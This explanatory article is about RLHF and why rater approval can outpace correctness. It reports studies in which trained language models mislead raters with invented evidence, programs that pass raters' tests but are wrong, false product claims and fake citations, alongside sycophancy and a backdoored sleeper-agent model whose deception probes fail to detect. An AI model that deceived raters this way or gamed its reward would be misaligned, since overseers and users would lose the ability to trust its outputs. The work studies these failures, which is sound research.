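# When human approval rises faster than correctness during feedback training: exploited raters or a noisy proxy

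## Approval, correctness and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but people can usually recognize one, as with summaries or advice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as an important technical tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. Because the people judging the outputs can be wrong, a model may gain approval during training without becoming correct more often. Researchers disagree about what such a result shows.

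### The training pipeline

Training begins with a starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model that produces the outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) follows a typical recipe that OpenAI also used for its InstructGPT models. Its starting policy is a general language model that has had some further training on answers written by humans.

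Raters then judge the policy's outputs, most commonly by comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Training generates far more outputs than people could read, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters. The reward model is usually also a language model, modified to return a single number instead of text. It is trained to give higher numbers to the kind of answer raters preferred.

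In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part in this step. Some developers periodically collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model on them, but between those rounds the policy is trained only on the reward model's imitation of raters' judgments.

### Three quantities and two gaps

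Correctness is the share of outputs that are correct by a trusted standard, such as a full test suite for a program or the answer that experts reached without a time limit. Approval is the share of outputs that human raters judge correct. Proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, which usually comes from a reward model. The experiment with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) depends on distinguishing these three measures.

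A reward model may give a high proxy reward to an answer that any person would reject on sight, such as an unreadable summary full of the right words. This is a nuisance, but a developer can find the problem by showing a few outputs to people.

Approval can also diverge from correctness, and this second gap is the subject here. People can't detect it by looking at the outputs, because they are the ones making the mistake. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction. Their experiments cover only the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, which came from a large reward model instead of humans. They describe the mismatch between labels and what people actually want as a separate problem that their setup does not capture. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

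The gaps also differ in their units. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues had to shift theirs to make the starting policy average 0. Approval and correctness are both percentages of the same outputs, so the approval–correctness gap is approval minus correctness.

### What can move the gap

Write c for correctness, t for the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f for the false positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that raters approve. Approved outputs come from two places. A fraction c of all outputs is correct, and raters approve t of those. The remaining 1 − c is incorrect, and raters approve f of those. Hence

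approval = ct + (1 − c)f

and, subtracting c,

gap = (1 − c)f − c(1 − t).

The first term counts the wrong outputs that raters accept, and the second counts the correct outputs they reject. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for AI judges, which are language models that score outputs in place of a human. They build on a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The two kinds of mistake can cancel, so a gap of zero does not mean the judging is good. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its approval rate overstates accuracy for any model that is right less than 75% of the time, understates it for any model above that, and equals it at exactly 75%.

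Suppose a model is right half the time, and its raters approve 70% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones. The first row below gives the result, and each later row changes only one number.

| Change from the first row | c | t | f | Approval | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% | +5 |
| Correctness rises | 60% | 70% | 40% | 58% | −2 |
| Correctness falls | 40% | 70% | 40% | 52% | +12 |
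| Raters approve more incorrect outputs | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% | +15 |
| Raters approve more correct outputs | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | +15 |

When the model improves and the raters' error rates stay the same, approval rises by less than correctness and the gap shrinks. Approval equals f + c(t − f), so each additional point of correctness adds t − f points of approval, which is 0.3 in the example and can never exceed 1. If the gap widens while correctness holds steady or rises, then the error rates have changed. A fall in correctness widens the gap even if the error rates stay the same, but approval then falls too, provided raters approve correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. Rising approval with falling correctness therefore also points to changed error rates.

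The last two rows have the same approval and the same gap, but for different reasons. A higher t is harmless, since it means raters now recognize good answers they used to reject, perhaps because the model explains itself better. A higher f means raters approve more wrong answers. The gap is the same in both cases, so an experimenter also has to report the false positive rate.

Even a rise in f needs careful interpretation, because f depends on both the raters and the outputs. It can rise because wrong answers have become more convincing, because the raters had less time, or because the mix of errors has changed. Suppose half of the wrong outputs contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones, and raters approve 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. Then f is 40%. If training removes all the obvious errors and changes nothing else, f rises to 60%, although no wrong answer has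 become more persuasive. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training.

Measuring t and f once and then calculating correctness from approval, as c = (approval − f)/(t − f), also fails when error rates change. An analyst who measured 70% and 40% on the starting policy and then saw 65% approval after training would infer that the trained model is right 83% of the time. In the fourth row of the table, it is right half the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents this kind of failure with AI judges. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge's t − f was about 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one set of error rates to both models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy when the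 true difference was positive. A rater may likewise err at different rates on a starting policy and its trained successor.

### Measuring how hard training has pushed

Researchers usually follow a gap over the course of training, at a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different moments. Counting training steps is a crude way to place the checkpoints on a scale, because steps differ in size from one run to the next. The usual alternative is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's:

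KL = average of log [ p_trained(y) / p_start(y) ], taken over outputs y of the trained model.

The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favors outputs that the starting policy seldom produced. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats it as the amount of optimization done and gives a simple example. A procedure draws outputs from a model until one falls in a chosen set, then keeps that one. Its KL divergence from the original model is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. If one output in eight qualifies, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms.

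Many training setups penalize this distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the common objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how strong the penalty is. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales. At β = 1, if one output scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7. A lower β allows the policy to move further from its starting point to increase reward.

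Best-of-n sampling optimizes the same score without any training. One draws n outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model learns nothing, and every output that comes out is one it could already have produced, which makes the method a useful baseline for judging what training adds. Its KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, we rank the outputs by score, so that the rank u of a random output from the starting policy is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n such ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is about 0.6 for best-of-4, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000 and reached only about 10, so moving far from the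 starting policy by selection alone takes an enormous number of samples.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, close to exact only when the model rarely produces the same output twice among the n. For a model that answers yes or no with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, however large n becomes. More important for comparing training with selection, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a good deal and add little divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence works well for comparisons within one method but is poorly suited to comparing different methods, and that best-of-n and reinforcement learning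 look more alike when compared at the same proxy reward.

### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being useful once people start to optimize for it. The law covers several mechanisms, and the dispute over approval and correctness is largely about which of them is at work. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

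Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for its noise, so the true value is lower than the measured one. The applicant with the best score on an entrance exam is probably able but was probably also lucky, and would do somewhat worse on a second exam.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves outputs into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did. A wind gauge that works well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm stronger than it was built for.

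Causal Goodhart occurs when someone increases a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so quality doesn't improve. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering the register, but the students won't have learned more. In an example from Gao and colleagues that is closer to feedback training, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

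Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with a different goal, whose actions break the link between the measure and the original goal. In a well-known story that may be invented, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. Whether a language model under training can count as such an agent is disputed.

### The rival readings

Suppose that approval and the false positive rate both rise from checkpoint to checkpoint while correctness stays flat. One interpretation is that the model has learned to exploit its raters, because training reinforced ways of presenting wrong answers that lead people to accept them.

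Approval can also rise faster than correctness without the model learning to exploit raters. Optimizing hard enough for any imperfect measure produces outputs that look better than they are. Training may select outputs whose ratings are too high by chance, or it may change the outputs in ways that make previously reliable ratings unreliable.

The gap may instead result from flaws in the experiment. A badly chosen reward signal, hurried raters or an unsound standard of correctness could each produce a gap that careful practice would avoid.

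The explanations lead to different predictions. If the errors are one rater's noise, most of them should disappear when a second rater judges the same outputs, but a weakness that people share would mislead the second rater too. If selection alone explains the gap, best-of-n sampling from the untrained model should produce a gap of similar size at the same proxy reward.

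## The case that the model learns to exploit raters

A reward model that imitates raters also learns their mistakes. If people tend to accept confident arguments without checking them, the reward model will tend to score such arguments highly, and training will lead the policy to produce more of them. Those arguments should then persuade people too, because the reward model learned this weakness from people. Wen and colleagues set out this hypothesis and tested it with human raters. They call the predicted behavior "U-Sophistry". The U stands for unintended, in contrast to many earlier experiments in which researchers made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive people.

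The hypothesis assumes that raters have weaknesses a model could exploit. Research cited by Wen and colleagues found that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from an AI system that was right half the time. They accepted more answers when they also saw the system's reasoning or an explanation. When the explanation gave only the case for an answer, an especially large share of the answers they accepted were wrong. That share was smallest when the explanation covered both the answer's merits and its faults.

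The weaknesses must also carry over from the reward model to people. They might not, because the policy could learn tricks that raise its proxy reward but don't fool anyone. An experiment therefore needs people to evaluate the outputs.

### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks where a computer could check correctness but a hurried person would struggle to. The first uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The researchers kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and write an argument for it. The second uses APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. Each test runs a program on one input and checks the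 output, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The starting policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs, which had first learned to imitate example answers. The researchers then trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in common use for RLHF. There were three setups, each with its own reward:

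- For questions, a general reward model learned from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one.
- Also for questions, a task-specific reward model learned from about 8,500 human judgments of answers with arguments. The people who made those judgments had no time limit.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

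The programming reward stood in for human feedback because there were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the reward was also based on a few simple tests. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts.

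Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge answers to questions and 20 to judge programs. After a trial round they kept 35 and 10, dropping those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. This should have made the remaining raters harder to fool. Question raters had three minutes and could consult the passage, while program raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which model had produced an output or saw the same problem twice. Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

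Each dataset contributed 250 questions. The researchers drew 200 from questions where the two models were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, and 50 from questions where only one was right. They reweighted the results to restore the natural proportions. When restricted to questions that both models got wrong, the false positive rate is based on about 100 questions per setup.

For the QuALITY results, that restriction holds both the question and the wrong answer fixed. Each question has only one wrong option, so two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. If raters accept it more often from the trained model, the cause must be the model's argument or chance differences between raters. The control is weaker for programs, because two programs can fail the same problem in different ways, and the trained model's error may be harder to find.

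### What changed after training

Approval rose in all three setups, and raters became worse at telling right from wrong.

| Setup | Change in approval (points) | False positive rate | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

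Correctness barely improved. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to a version of the results in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies respond to changes in reward. The gap between approval and correctness therefore widened by 11.2 points in that setup.

The last column of the table helps identify which kind of mistake widened the gap. The share of wrong verdicts is accepted incorrect outputs plus rejected correct ones, and the gap is the first minus the second. Adding the change in wrong verdicts to the change in the gap and halving the result gives the change in accepted incorrect outputs. With the general reward model this is (7.4 + 11.2)/2, or 9.3 points, while rejected correct outputs fell by 1.9 points. For the other two setups, the calculation has to treat correctness as unchanged. On that assumption, accepted incorrect programs rose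 by about 14 points and rejected correct programs hardly changed, while with the task-specific reward model, accepted incorrect outputs rose by about 11 points and rejected correct ones by about 5. The smaller shifts could easily be chance in a sample of 250, but in every setup most of the change came from raters accepting more incorrect outputs.

The 58.5% error rate is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of it may come from counting "unsure" as rejection, which makes an unsure verdict on a correct answer an error. But this cannot explain the higher false positive rates, because an unsure verdict on an incorrect answer counts as right. Raters also became more certain of their mistakes. They more often gave full confidence to incorrect answers on questions, while the increase on programs was mainly at 75% confidence.

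Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models to check whether a few gullible raters could have produced these results. The error rate was higher on the trained model for 76% of raters with the general reward model, 71% with the task-specific one and 90% for programs. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result comes from only ten people, and its p-value is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests also measure only variation between raters. Each setup compares one starting policy with one trained model, so the tests don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

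Raters also did not try less hard on the trained model's outputs. On programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both models, so the time limit was a real constraint, since most people would need well over three minutes to read the whole passage. The researchers did not vary the time limit or the skill of the raters, so the effect could be smaller for raters with more time or skill.

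### How the wrong answers changed

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs alongside the reasons raters gave for their verdicts. In question answering, both the starting policy and the trained model invented evidence, but the starting policy's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. The starting policy supported the wrong answer with a loose general explanation. The trained model supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including named researchers and sums in billions of dollars, and the rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing.

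The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and then endorsed the other, which revealed the error. After training, it more often argued for the same option throughout, and its reasoning errors tended to be in a single step that raters missed.

The programs changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Incorrect programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. They also had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complex control flow, and raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests. The trained model also wrote less code that crashes on unusual inputs, one of the first things raters looked for.

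Passing the raters' tests is the clearest case of a weakness carrying over from the proxy to people. The reward covered only two simple tests per problem, and the raters wrote tests that the model had never encountered. Still, a program that passes more simple tests may be better, even if it doesn't pass all 34 or so tests in the full suite. Wen and colleagues give full-suite pass rates for four pairs of incorrect programs. In two pairs, the trained model's program passed fewer tests than the starting policy's, for example 26.8% against 58.3%, and in the other two it passed more. Raters were plainly misled in the first two cases, but in the others they may have been responding partly to real improvement.

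Better-constructed wrong answers also do not show what training selected for. The reward may have favored well-supported, consistent arguments whatever their conclusion, in which case arguments for correct answers would improve too, and wrong answers would become more convincing as a by-product. Or training may have made existing kinds of error more common without creating new ones. This happened in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), where the wrong programs that incomplete unit tests rewarded were already among the model's outputs before training.

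A reward based on unchecked judgments could be expected to encourage invented evidence, since a made-up source looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared models before and after post-training, the stages of training, often including RLHF, that turn a general language model into an assistant. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in most of the base models. A scoring model based only on the surface features of citations rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. But a model that is only following the instruction to provide sources could behave the same way. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is the cause would require an experiment that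 changes the reward during training.

### Changing the reward

As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, rewarding a question answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every unit test. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. On programs, raters' confidence better predicted whether their judgments were right.

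This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning makes any model more misleading, regardless of the reward. The researchers also take the rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute whether the original setup was realistic in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

On questions, however, the comparison changed two things at once, because the new reward was accurate but also ignored the written argument. Training therefore did not reward the model for writing well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". A reward for correct answers with good arguments would have been a harder test, because the model could still have become more persuasive when wrong. The programming comparison doesn't have this problem, since the program is the whole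 output.

### Looking for the error inside the model

If the trained model had some internal record that an answer was wrong, a developer might be able to detect it without relying on raters. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. On the RLHF-trained programming model, the same approach did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and tuned its settings.

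Wen and colleagues conclude that a detector that works on deliberately induced deception may fail on unintended deception. Their result does not show that the model had no internal information about its errors. Naboulsi interprets it as a failure of the probe to transfer from one task to another.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a probe that failed although the information was present. A model learned through rewards to report a secret value, either 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly all of them backwards. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe could not separate the true value from the rewarded answer because the two always match in conversations with allies. The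 task was much simpler than judging a program, because the prompt stated the secret value.

The exploitation hypothesis can hold even if the model has no internal record that its answers are wrong. Training reinforces whatever the proxy rewards, which can include persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

### Following the gap during training

Wen and colleagues measured human approval only on the starting policy and the final model. Their results therefore cannot show whether approval and correctness rose together for a while before a gap opened, or whether the gap opened immediately. They also cannot show how the gap grew with KL divergence.

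Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tracked a similar gap throughout training, although they used a large language model in place of the human. They trained a chatbot to advise simulated shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of product features that was hidden from the shopper, who rated the service right after the conversation. The researchers also calculated the true benefit to the shopper, which was −1 for a purchase that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit fell sharply and ended below zero.

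In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. Ignorance is a less likely explanation here than in the question-answering experiment, because the chatbot had access to the product information.

Liang and colleagues then simulated the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the simulated shopper before asking for a rating, so a false promise could no longer earn a good score. Under this feedback, the true benefit rose during training. The two versions differed in what the rater knew when giving the score, so this is fairly direct evidence that the rater's ignorance had caused the false claims.

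A study with 200 people tested chatbots trained in each way. Immediately after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.74 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on feedback after the outcome. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's average rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The true benefit averaged −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second. Participants did not rate the starting policy, so the human part of the study does not show how much satisfaction rose during training.

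## The case that selecting on a noisy measure is enough

According to the regressional reading, named after regressional Goodhart, random errors in the scores are enough to make measured quality rise faster than true quality, because the top-ranked outputs are usually ones whose scores were raised by error. This can happen even if the raters have no particular weakness and the model learns nothing.

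### Quality plus noise

Let X be an output's true quality and Z a random error that is independent of it. The proxy score is their sum, P = X + Z. When X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an output with score P is

E[X | P] = E[X] + (P − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

E stands for an average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. The term in parentheses is the difference between the output's score and the average score. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. It is 1 when scores contain no noise and close to 0 when they are nearly all noise.

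The fraction is the slope of a regression of quality, X, on score, P, which equals the covariance of X and P divided by the variance of P. Because P = X + Z and Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z). The fraction is therefore Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose that X and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1. The slope is 1/2, and scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of ten outputs has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09.

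| Outputs drawn | Expected proxy score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Quality improves from row to row, but the gap between score and quality also widens, even though the model never changes. More accurate scoring narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the noise variance were 1/4 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs would have a score of 2.80 and a quality of 2.24.

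Each further gain requires many more draws. The simple model used here comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that value when n is large. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, score and quality both grow roughly with the square root of the divergence.

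Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because every inexact measure is subject to it. Even if the measure's errors average zero over all outputs, they can average above zero among the selected outputs.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated.

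If three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so the estimate for the chosen option can be considerably too high even when the analyst usually picks the best one.

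More candidates make the curse worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites auction research in which groups of three or four bidders earned part of the predicted profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. The winning bidder tends to have overestimated the prize, and a larger group is likely to include a larger overestimate.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. If every option has the same prior and the same noise, this adjustment is the formula for E[X | P] above. It then corrects the analyst's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, because it moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the same value. A developer who used it would know how much of a high score to believe, but would still select the same outputs.

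### When errors favor one kind of output

Raters' errors may favor outputs of a particular kind, whereas independent noise affects good and bad outputs alike. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how optimization amplifies such a bias. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any behavior that can be scored within fixed limits.

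The theorem starts from the ideal solution to training with a KL penalty, which reweights the starting policy's outputs by w = exp(βr), where r is the reward. Beirami and colleagues use β for the penalty strength. Here β is the inverse of that strength, so a higher value means stronger optimization.

Let g be 1 for outputs that show the behavior and 0 for all others, and let E be an average over the starting policy's outputs. Before training, the behavior's frequency is E[g]. Afterward it is E[gw]/E[w], because each output now counts in proportion to its weight. Subtracting the first from the second gives (E[gw] − E[g]E[w])/E[w], and the numerator is the covariance of g and w:

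change in frequency = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

Since E[w] is always positive, a behavior becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive. For a behavior with starting frequency q, the change in its frequency can also be written as q(1 − q)(w₁ − w₀)/E[w], where w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without the behavior. Other things being equal, the factor q(1 − q) makes the change small for behaviors that the starting policy almost never or almost always shows.

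When optimization is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × q(1 − q) × (mean reward with the behavior − mean reward without it)

Suppose 20% of outputs show a behavior, their mean reward is 0.5 higher than that of the rest, and β is 1. The behavior's frequency then rises by about 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If rewards do not vary within the two groups, the exact formula gives a rise of 9 points, and at β = 4 it gives a final frequency of 65%.

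A modest bias is enough to produce such a reward advantage. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two outputs' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. An advantage of 0.5 means raters prefer the higher-reward output 62% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that when raters' choices fit this model, the mean reward gap between the two kinds of output equals the average log-odds over pairs with one of each.

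However, winning most comparisons does not guarantee that agreement will become more common. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so weak optimization would make it less common.

Best-of-n has its own version of the theorem. Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. That output wins if the other n − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. Hence

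change in frequency = n × Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹)

If 20% of outputs show the behavior, and those outputs have an average u of 0.6 against 0.475 for the others, best-of-2 raises the frequency to 24%. The formula is exact for actual sampling if no draws tie for the highest score.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

To apply the theorem to the gap between approval and correctness, let the behavior be "incorrect, but raters approve". The model is again right half the time, and raters approve 70% of its correct outputs and 40% of its incorrect ones. Suppose the reward is 1 for approved outputs and 0 for the rest. At β = 1, approved outputs have a weight of about 2.7 and rejected ones a weight of 1.

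| Kind of output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 35% | 48.9% |
| Correct, rejected | 15% | 7.7% |
| Incorrect, approved | 20% | 28.0% |
| Incorrect, rejected | 30% | 15.4% |

Approval rises from 55% to 77% and correctness from 50% to 57%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 20. The false positive rate rises from 40% to 64% only because the policy produces the approved outputs more often. The outputs themselves are the same as before, and raters judge each one the same way.

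Reweighting could therefore account for an increase about as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured with their task-specific reward model. They restricted the comparison to questions that both models got wrong, but this does not rule out reweighting, because the starting policy could have written many arguments for the same wrong answer, and training may have made the more convincing ones more common.

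It is harder to explain why correctness barely improved in their experiments, since correctness rises by almost 7 points in the example. Under this kind of reward, correctness stays flat only if incorrect outputs earn approval as often as correct ones. Overall, raters approved the starting policies' correct outputs more often than their incorrect ones. But the training rewards did not come from those raters and may have tracked correctness less closely.

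Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop a behavior from increasing. It subtracts log(w₁/w₀)/β from the reward of every output that shows the behavior. In the example with the 20% starting frequency and constant rewards within each group, that amount is 0.5. To apply the correction to sycophancy, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with the user. For wrong answers that raters approve, the developer would need to know which approved answers are wrong, which the raters cannot tell them.

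### Testing the direction of change

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor sycophantic answers. They built prompts from factual question sets in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply by asking "Are you sure?" In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They then scored the responses with reward models trained on human comparisons.

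On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply than when they only suggested an answer.

The researchers next tested whether this reward gap predicted the effect of optimization, using a different model to generate the answers. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and fewer on prompts where it was higher for correction. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting policy.

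The best-of-n result is good evidence for the predicted direction of the change, especially since the responses used to measure the gap came from other models, but it does not test the predicted size. The instructions to agree may also have made the responses more encouraging, and the reward models could have scored that tone higher regardless of agreement. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The PPO result is harder to interpret because the reward was higher for correction on most prompts, so an overall rise in sycophancy fits the theorem only if the increases on the other prompts outweighed the decreases.

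### What the reading predicts

With independent normal noise, expected quality rises linearly with the proxy score. Average quality therefore never falls as selection raises the score, and anyone who knows the variances of quality and noise can calculate the gap between score and quality in advance. The gap should also disappear when new raters judge the selected outputs, unless they share the first raters' errors.

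Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the calculation on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions of an instruction and scored them on a small set of questions. Under the simplest rule, the model kept the highest-scoring version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 other questions. They predicted the shortfall from the spread of true effects in a separate pilot and from the noise, which they estimated using the answers to individual questions.

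With 16 selection questions, the predicted overstatement of first-round gains averaged 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement averaged 9.1. With 64 questions, the prediction was 3.8 and the observed value was 3.2. Predictions for single settings were much less accurate. In one setting the prediction was 5.9 points and the observed value was 1.9, and in another they were 7.0 and 12.9, each based on only four to six accepted versions. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the runs, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast.

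The same experiments produced a result much like approval rising while correctness stays flat. In eight runs on a set of banking questions, selection with 16 questions raised the measured score by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the other 600 questions fell by 0.6 points, a difference well within chance. Most of the noise in these runs was random error from using so few questions, but raters' mistakes need not be random.

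### When quality falls

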